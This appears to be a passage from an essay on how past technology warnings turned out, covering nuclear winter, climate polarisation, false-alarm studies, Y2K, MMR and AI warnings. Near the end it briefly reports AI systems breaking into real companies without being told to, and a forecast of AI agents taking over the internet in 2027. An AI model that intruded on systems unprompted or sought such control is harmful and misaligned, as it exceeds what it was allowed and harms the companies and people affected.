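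Sagan (1983) wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that the team's calculations for volcanoes had agreed well with measurements. But eruptions generally cooled the Earth by a fraction of a degree, so this agreement was weak evidence that the model could predict a cooling dozens of times larger. The model also represented the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. The team acknowledged in its *Science* paper that this heat might reduce the cooling by about 30% inland and 70% on the coasts.

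### Missile defence and deterrence

In March 1983, Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Sagan opposed it, and the new theory strengthened the case against it. A shield that stopped 98% of a 5,000-megaton attack would still let through 100 megatons, enough to cause a nuclear winter if the 1983 estimate was right. Sagan (1983) argued in the journal *Foreign Affairs* for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, below the level that could cause a nuclear winter.

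Reagan's Defense Department claimed that its arms build-up would prevent a nuclear war, and with it a nuclear winter, according to Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*. In March 1985 the department acknowledged that a war could cause a global deep freeze but saw no need to reconsider its strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. Sagan told a congressional hearing that he would have given the department's study a D if a student had written it. By then both sides accepted that nuclear winter was possible. They disagreed about whether more weapons made war less likely, which could not be settled with climate models.

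### Milder models and burning oil wells

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a model that included winds, rain and ocean heat. They found less than half the cooling originally estimated, and compared the result to autumn instead of winter. They gave the most apocalyptic conclusions "a vanishingly low level of probability", though they still expected serious damage to crops. Michael MacCracken, another climate modeller, told the documentary series Retro Report that researchers using more global models found a climatic effect, but nothing like the one Sagan described.

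The original team conceded little. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues argued that the many corrections since 1983 had largely cancelled one another out. They also said the first paper had underrated the danger of severe ozone loss over the northern hemisphere.

As war began in the Gulf in January 1991, Sagan publicly warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke blackened the midday sky over parts of the Gulf and cooled the area by several degrees, but little of it rose high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long, and it did not disrupt farming in Asia. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

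The failure was weaker evidence against nuclear winter itself. The concentrated heat of a burning city might lift smoke much higher than hundreds of separate oil fires do. Height matters because rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, whereas smoke in the stratosphere can last for years. But Sagan had made the comparison himself, so critics could fairly hold him to it.

Researchers have not settled how severe a nuclear winter would be. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, sets out what scientists know about each step from explosion to famine. The committee did no modelling of its own. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's stockpiles could supply, and it suggested scenarios ranging from one detonation to 2,000. There is evidence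 that intense fires can lift smoke into the lower stratosphere, but existing models are poor at predicting how high smoke from a burning city would rise. The committee counted fires and their emissions among the least certain steps and recommended that several groups run the same scenarios and compare their results.

It also warned that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. For example, the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere depends on how much material burns, how much of it turns to soot and how much of the soot rises high enough. If each estimate could be half or double the true figure, the final amount could be eight times too low or too high. With a central estimate of τ = 4, the true value could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 32, so the soot could let through anything from 61% of direct sunlight to almost none. Reasonable scientists can therefore still disagree, and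 *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes them as divided.

### Whether going public too early cost credibility

Sagan described nuclear winter to the public in *Parade* on 30 October 1983, before the scientific paper appeared. On Halloween, he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished the theory "were only a ghost story" (Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) pointed out that the article came before the paper, and Powell, in a master's thesis, accuses the team of putting hype ahead of normal scientific review. On this view, the milder results of 1986 damaged the theory more than they should have because the public had already heard the most frightening version.

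About 100 scientists had examined the findings at a closed meeting in April 1983, and the paper was already in press when Sagan wrote his *Foreign Affairs* article, so the charge that the team avoided review is too strong. The public heard about the findings only 54 days before the paper was published, so waiting for the journal would have changed little.

Waiting about three years for other groups to replicate the result would also have been risky. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, some policymakers in Reagan's administration thought a nuclear war was winnable, or at least survivable. If Sagan was even partly right, their planning rested on a serious error. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had said the theory increased his concern about nuclear war. Gorbachev had many other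 reasons to want arms control, so this is only modest evidence that the warning helped. Publicity also brought in other modellers, whose work corrected the first estimates.

Nobody seems to have measured trust in Sagan's team before and after the campaign, so it is hard to judge how much credibility the team lost. The warning's early date probably did less harm than the way Sagan presented the theory. He tied an uncertain estimate to a demand for deep arms cuts, which gave supporters of Reagan's policy a reason to distrust the estimate. He later made a forecast about Kuwait that proved wrong within months. If the team had published a wide range of outcomes and kept its advice on arsenals separate, it would have had less to retract in 1986.

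### Climate evidence before the party gap

Climate scientists had much longer to make their case before the parties took sides. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The panel found "no reason to doubt that climate changes will result" if carbon dioxide kept rising. In its first report, published in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, said it was certain that emissions would strengthen the greenhouse effect and forecast warming of about 0.3 °C per decade.

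The IPCC did not yet claim to have detected this effect in the temperature record, and thought that clear detection might take a decade or more. In 1992 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the United Nations climate convention, and the Senate approved it. In 1995 the IPCC's second report concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate.

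In 1997 Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* traces how their views diverged up to 2008, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives figures for March 2026.

| Year | Effects have begun: Democrats / Republicans | Gap | Mainly human causes: Democrats / Republicans | Gap |
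|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% / 47% | −1 | not asked | |
| 2001 | about 60% / 49% | about 11 | 72% / 52% | 20 |
| 2008 | 76% / 41% | 35 | 73% / 42% | 31 |
| 2026 | 82% / 28% | 54 | 90% / 28% | 62 |

The partisan gap on whether warming has begun grew mainly because Democrats moved 36 points towards the scientists' view, while Republicans moved 19 points away from it. A partisan gap can therefore widen even as many people are persuaded. On the cause of warming, Republicans moved more than Democrats, by 24 points compared with 18.

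Republicans also became more aware that scientists agreed about warming, but did not become more convinced themselves. Between 1997 and 2008, the share who said most scientists believed warming was occurring rose from 39% to 56%, while the share who thought its effects had begun fell. The share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 34% to 59% over the same period, and to 71% by 2026.

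Opinion on policy is just as divided. In a Pew poll reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question.

### What drove the parties apart

One explanation for the divide is that cutting emissions would be expensive. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, while developing countries faced no limits. Cheap substitutes had eased the dispute over ozone, but coal and oil had no comparable substitutes. In July 1997, before voters divided over the science, senators of both parties had already objected to the cost, voting 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing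 countries or would seriously harm the economy.

The political psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for a climate treaty in late 1997, and found that the views of the two parties' supporters moved apart within months. In a later experiment by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about warming when the proposed remedy relied on the free market, but only 22% did when it relied on regulation. The experiment shows that disliking a remedy can change what people say about the facts, but it does not show how much of the gap since 1997 arose this way.

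The best-known explanation for the political divide over climate change is an organised effort to spread doubt about the science. Oreskes and Conway (2022) restate the argument of their book *Merchants of Doubt*, that conservative hostility to "Big Government" lay behind the denial of climate change. Their historical evidence comes largely from the papers and careers of a small group of scientists. Three of them founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile shield, and the institute later disputed the evidence on climate change. According to an H-Environment roundtable, Oreskes examined nearly a thousand scientific papers on climate change for a 2004 article and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing it. The public dispute therefore did not reflect a similar split in the research.

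Documents can show what the campaigners did, but not how many voters they persuaded. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula looked for the campaign's messages in news coverage from 1984 to 2014. People and groups who denied climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014, while Republican doubt grew.

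Merkley and Stecula put more weight on party cues, especially those from the opposing party. Democratic politicians featured in more than half of climate stories at some points, and almost always supported action. Republicans featured less and less, and during George W. Bush's presidency fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science. In 2007, the year after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he appeared in more than half of Fox News climate stories. On this account, many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to Democrats' repeated warnings.

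Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism and compared it with party cues in the news. Democratic cues tended to come before rises in Republican scepticism. In their experiment with 3,000 people, Republicans became more sceptical after learning that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science.

These findings do not rule out organised doubt as a cause of the party gap. Most of the industry's denials came around the time of Kyoto, when news stories stressed uncertainty most and the gap was beginning to open. A campaign that peaked early could have had lasting effects. Merkley and Stecula accept that it may also have worked by persuading Republican politicians. Their counts of news stories may understate the influence of commentators such as Rush Limbaugh, who, according to Dunlap, began attacking both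 the evidence and the proposed emissions cuts in the 1990s.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares public views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed political news closely were more sceptical of climate change than other conservatives, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. Distrust of scientists alone should not produce this difference between the two subjects.

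In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States is the only country in Tesler's comparison where interest in politics strongly predicts both conservatives' doubt and liberals' belief. Tesler's survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted human-caused warming.

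This is the strongest evidence for party cues, because three different comparisons point the same way. But we can't tell from it how much of the gap the cues explain, and a single news story may have very little effect. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views. The climate gap, however, grew over nearly three decades in which the cues were repeated.

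The explanations are hard to separate because the Kyoto treaty, the industry campaign and the Clinton administration's advocacy came at about the same time. The parties were also moving apart on the environment in general. Dunlap points to a noticeable gap between them in congressional votes after Republicans won the House in 1994. Climate change might have divided voters somewhat even without a treaty or a campaign of denial.

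### Sarewitz's case that more science can make things worse

*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) offers a different explanation of why evidence fails to end disputes. Sarewitz argues that because nature is so complicated, careful researchers produce a huge supply of sound facts, from which each side can assemble a case that suits its values. He blames this "excess of objectivity" rather than bad research or dishonest scientists.

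Training in different sciences can also align with different values. In the dispute over genetically modified maize in Mexico, geneticists tended to ask whether a technique controlled a particular plant's traits, while ecologists tended to ask how the plant might affect its surroundings. They would have asked different questions even without financial conflicts of interest.

More research can also increase uncertainty. For about a decade, studies of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, suggested that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water seeped through the rock each year. Engineers then dug a tunnel and found traces of Cold War bomb tests 300 metres down, which meant some water had reached that depth in less than 50 years. Outside experts raised the estimate to between 1 and 30 millimetres.

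Sarewitz concludes that people should first argue openly about their values, through politics, and then use science to pursue the goals they agree on. He points to the disputed 2000 presidential election, which courts settled in 36 days without establishing the true vote count in Florida. He suspects that a panel of experts would still have been arguing over what counted as a valid vote.

Nuclear winter fits the argument fairly well, because Sagan and the Pentagon took the same possibility as support for opposite policies. Later research gave each side more to cite: supporters of the arms build-up could cite the milder cooling projected in 1986, and supporters of disarmament could cite the ozone losses in the 1990 paper. Four decades of work also raised new questions about fires and smoke. But research corrected the first model's neglect of oceans and winds, so the facts available to each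 side were not all equally good.

Climate change is a better test, because Sarewitz made a prediction that can be compared with what happened later. In 2004 sceptics could cite satellite data that seemed to show the lower atmosphere warming more slowly than the surface. Sarewitz wrote that resolving the discrepancy "would not really solve anything". Researchers traced much of it to errors in the data. A federal review reported in 2006 that the significant discrepancy had gone, but the partisan gap over climate change kept growing.

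His account is less successful at explaining who divided over what. It applies well to disputes about regional damage or the cost of cutting emissions, on which researchers can reach different answers. It does not explain why so many Republicans reject a human cause, on which researchers had largely come to agree, or why the United States differs from other countries, where people had access to the same research. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) observes that the American controversy had become more bitter after 20 years and $25 billion of research. Both happened, but Tesler's comparison between countries suggests that politics caused more of the bitterness than research did.

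### Why early evidence was not enough

Early evidence was not enough to stop climate change from polarising Americans. The Charney report came out 18 years before Gallup found the parties still level on the issue, and the IPCC's first report came out seven years before. The experts' agreement was also generally visible in the news. In a separate study, Merkley found that almost 60% of relevant climate coverage included experts who supported the consensus, compared with about 30% for genetically modified food, which nonetheless largely stayed out of party politics.

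Supporters of early testing could fairly object that the Charney report rested mostly on theory and models, but scientists had detected a human influence on the climate by 1995, before the gap between the parties appeared. A stronger objection is that nobody asked politicians in advance what result would change their minds, so no one had to abandon a stated test. Early evidence may also have delayed the division, or helped to persuade the Democrats who changed their views. The climate case shows that early evidence is not enough to prevent division, but a single case cannot show that it has no effect.

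Warnings about recursive self-improvement (RSI) could divide the parties in the same way if a credible measurement showed AI research speeding up while one party championed a costly treaty. President Trump's comparison of AI warnings with climate change makes this more likely, because it encourages Republicans to see RSI as another danger that the news exaggerates.

Tesler's experiment suggests that Republican politicians who accepted the evidence could have narrowed the gap. In 2008 the party nominated one such politician for president, John McCain, who had proposed laws to limit carbon emissions. Dunlap wondered that spring whether Republican voters would follow him. Instead, the share of Republicans who told Gallup that warming had begun fell from 41% to 29% by 2010. By then McCain had lost the election, and Democrats were trying to pass a climate bill.

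## How often disputed warnings about technology proved right

President Trump compared AI warnings with climate change, inviting people to judge a new alarm by an old one. Someone who cannot assess recursive self-improvement (RSI) might reasonably want to know how often warnings about technology come true. Gene splicing, ozone, nuclear winter and climate change are a poor sample because people remember them for being dramatic. Two studies have counted longer lists of cases, and their results look very different.

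### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary for a 2001 volume on ignored warnings, but received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the agency published in 2013, describes a more thorough search. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them in four works.

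A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. The researchers relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, and otherwise on journal articles. The table counts the verdicts in their published list.

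| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four false alarms out of 88 is not an error rate, because 32 of the risks are unsettled and the researchers excluded 11 alarms that regulators had not acted on, whether or not those alarms were true. If all 32 unsettled risks proved harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise to 36.

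The list began with cases named by critics of regulation, which should have favoured the critics because they had every reason to choose their best examples. If the verdicts are right, the low count of false alarms is a good reply to those critics, but it is weak evidence about warnings in general. Critics seldom write about warnings that everyone came to accept, and they may have missed needless rules that attracted no attention. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, but they did not count ignored warnings by the same method.

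The verdicts are open to dispute too. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) responds to an earlier article on the same 88 cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objects that the researchers called some risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Cox argues that even a nonexistent risk could be classed as real by such criteria. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

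One of the four false alarms shows that experts can agree early and still be wrong. In January 1976 a flu strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The outbreak fitted several popular theories about when epidemics recur. Experts who met President Gerald Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress paid for it with little debate. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare neurological disease.

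Hansen and Tickner say that more research could not have prevented any of the four mistakes, but their own account of the flu programme gives some reason to doubt this. Officials had evidence that the virus might be mild, because British researchers had given it to six volunteers, who developed minor symptoms at worst. A member of the government's advisory committee had also suggested a cheaper option, storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee hardly discussed it. Agreement between experts and politicians avoided a partisan dispute, but it may also have made it easier to ignore the doubters.

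### Warnings from 1948 to 1971

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur started from public controversies instead of critics' complaints. Mazur took 31 health warnings from a collection of controversies that Edward Lawless published in 1977, on subjects including DDT, fluoridation, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests, and judged them using 30 to 50 years of later research. Resources' review of the book reports that 18 (58%) were valid and 13 were not. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the share of all such warnings that were valid could have been between about 40% and 75%.

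Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished the true warnings. They were more likely to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a citizens' group. They also tended to appear when few other health threats were in the news. Warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest. If the same holds for AI, a company's promotion of its warnings is not evidence that they are false.

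These signs have important exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about DDT, was a writer with some scientific training who did not work at a research institution. Her book also followed two scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Mazur chose the signs after learning how the cases had turned out, and with only 31 cases, some patterns could be due to chance. The signs are also hard to apply to RSI, since the first prominent figures came from a company that sells the technology and appeared amid many other alarms about AI.

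The two studies can't be combined into a single base rate, because Mazur asked whether a warning was true, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether regulators had acted on a false one. Hansen and Tickner also took some of their cases from Mazur and sometimes judged them differently. For example, Mazur counts the cranberry scare as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner consider it unsettled.

The share of warnings that appear to have been right depends heavily on how researchers find their cases. Suppose scientists issue 200 warnings and half are right. Newspapers turn 60 of the true warnings and 40 of the false ones into controversies, so a study of controversies finds that 60% were right. Critics of regulation write about 10 of the true warnings and 50 of the false ones, so a study of their complaints finds that 17% were right. Pooling the two lists gives 44%, but the true figure is 50%. The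 real lists of controversies and critics' complaints are both mostly about health and the environment, so even a reliable base rate from them would be a weak guide to AI, which might speed up its own development.

### The year 2000 problem

Some warnings are hard to judge as right or wrong because people act on them. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers could test for the fault by setting a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at one of its plants, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out, according to Thomas (2017). Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile system also failed a test.

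American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem, and 1 January 2000 passed with only minor failures. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending had been necessary. Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money spent worldwide was wasted, and that organisations could have repaired most systems after they failed.

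The quiet New Year in the United States cannot settle whether the Y2K warnings were right, because both sides expected it. Countries that had prepared less are more informative. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious failures. Many small businesses that had not prepared also had little trouble.

Suppose someone initially thinks the danger was as likely to be serious as exaggerated. In a well-prepared country, a quiet New Year might have a 90% chance if the danger was serious and a 95% chance if it was exaggerated, so learning of one would raise the probability of exaggeration only from 50% to 51%. In an unprepared country, the chances might be 30% and 95%, and learning that New Year was quiet there too would raise the probability from 51% to 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Italy matters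 more to the argument than the United States does.

Defenders of the repairs reply that even the unprepared countries had some protection. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that suppliers distributed corrected software worldwide. If this raised the chance of a quiet New Year in an unprepared country from 30% to 60%, the final figure in the example would be 63% instead of 77%. The Senate committee adds that some countries did a lot of work in the last two months and had staff ready to run systems by hand. Others kept quiet about failures, and 32 countries reported no incidents on an official international website although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

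Quiggin answers that Italy used computers widely, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. He adds that if Italy could benefit from American work, Australia could have too. That is a fair point about Australia, but somebody had to find the faults and write the corrections first.

The Y2K warning was partly right. The fault was real, and it harmed people where nobody fixed it. According to the Gulf Times, a system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The most frightening forecasts concerned chips built into equipment such as lifts and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but analysis of tests in the last months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

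So evidence for a cheaper response emerged before the deadline. Quiggin notes that the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, but none in critical systems came to light that year. Managers still had little reason to cut spending, because they could defend overspending by saying it had prevented a disaster, but risked blame and lawsuits if they spent too little and something broke.

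The parties did not divide over the problem either. The Senate committee had a Republican chairman and a Democratic vice-chairman, and a Democratic administration led the federal repairs. Early evidence may have helped, since any organisation could test its own machines. The deadline was also certain, and no large industry stood to lose from the repairs. RSI, by contrast, has no fixed date, outsiders cannot test claims about it on their own computers, and slowing it would cost powerful companies money.

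### A false claim that survived the evidence

The best-known false alarm concerned the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). It is not among Hansen and Tickner's four because regulators never restricted the vaccine. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet*, suggesting that the vaccine might be linked to bowel disease and autism. Parents or doctors had recalled that the first signs of autism appeared within two weeks of vaccination. This was very weak evidence, because children receive the vaccine at about the age when many parents first notice autism, so some children will show signs soon after vaccination by coincidence.

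Other researchers quickly tested the claim that the MMR vaccine was linked to autism. A large study published in 1999 and a Danish study of more than 500,000 children in 2002 both found no association. Several official reviews reached the same conclusion. In 2004 ten of the original authors withdrew their support for the findings, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

The public responded much more slowly. In England the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, long after the first large study. It took years to recover. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so people can keep making that argument whatever researchers find.

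The MMR case suggests that some people may go on believing a false claim even after independent groups promptly test it. Testing still helped, because it gave doctors and health agencies good reason to keep recommending the vaccine, and most parents continued to use it. But frightened parents may remember the first story better than the studies that refuted it. If someone exaggerated RSI and careful measurements later showed that AI research was not speeding up, some people would probably still fear RSI.

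### How AI warnings have fared

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

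OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2 in stages might explain why little harm occurred, as with the year 2000 problem, but nobody has shown whether the staged release prevented any. In August 2019 two computer science graduates published their own version of the full model, and no wave of abuse followed, which is partial evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. The company was right about the kinds of misuse to expect from later models. In May 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns from using its models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience.

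Dario Amodei gave a more specific warning in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this claim in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025, and found no significant difference in how many people in each group completed a core set of biology tasks.

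This is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit. If the groups were equal in size and 10% of the people without AI finished the tasks, AI would have had to raise that share to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps people with laboratory training, or what newer models can do. The absence of an attack so far is weak evidence either way, because such attacks were rare before AI and companies have added safeguards to their models.

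Warnings about cyberattacks have had the most mixed record. On 1 July 2026, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported the view that Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that AI systems could break into real companies without anyone telling them to. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

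People who expected AI to produce more attacks were therefore right, and "pure hype" was too strong a description. The prediction that AI would produce new kinds of attack that ordinary defences could not stop has not yet been proved right. The November report is an imperfect test of what Anthropic said about its own models, because many attackers were using cheap models that anyone can download.

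Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet goes further and covers a specific period, March to September 2027. If no takeover happens by then, critics may call the warning another false alarm, and Amodei's supporters may credit better security or slower development. Evaluators could help settle the dispute by testing the strongest models of that time on a sealed copy of a large network, with and without the new defences. They would first need to agree on what counts as a takeover.
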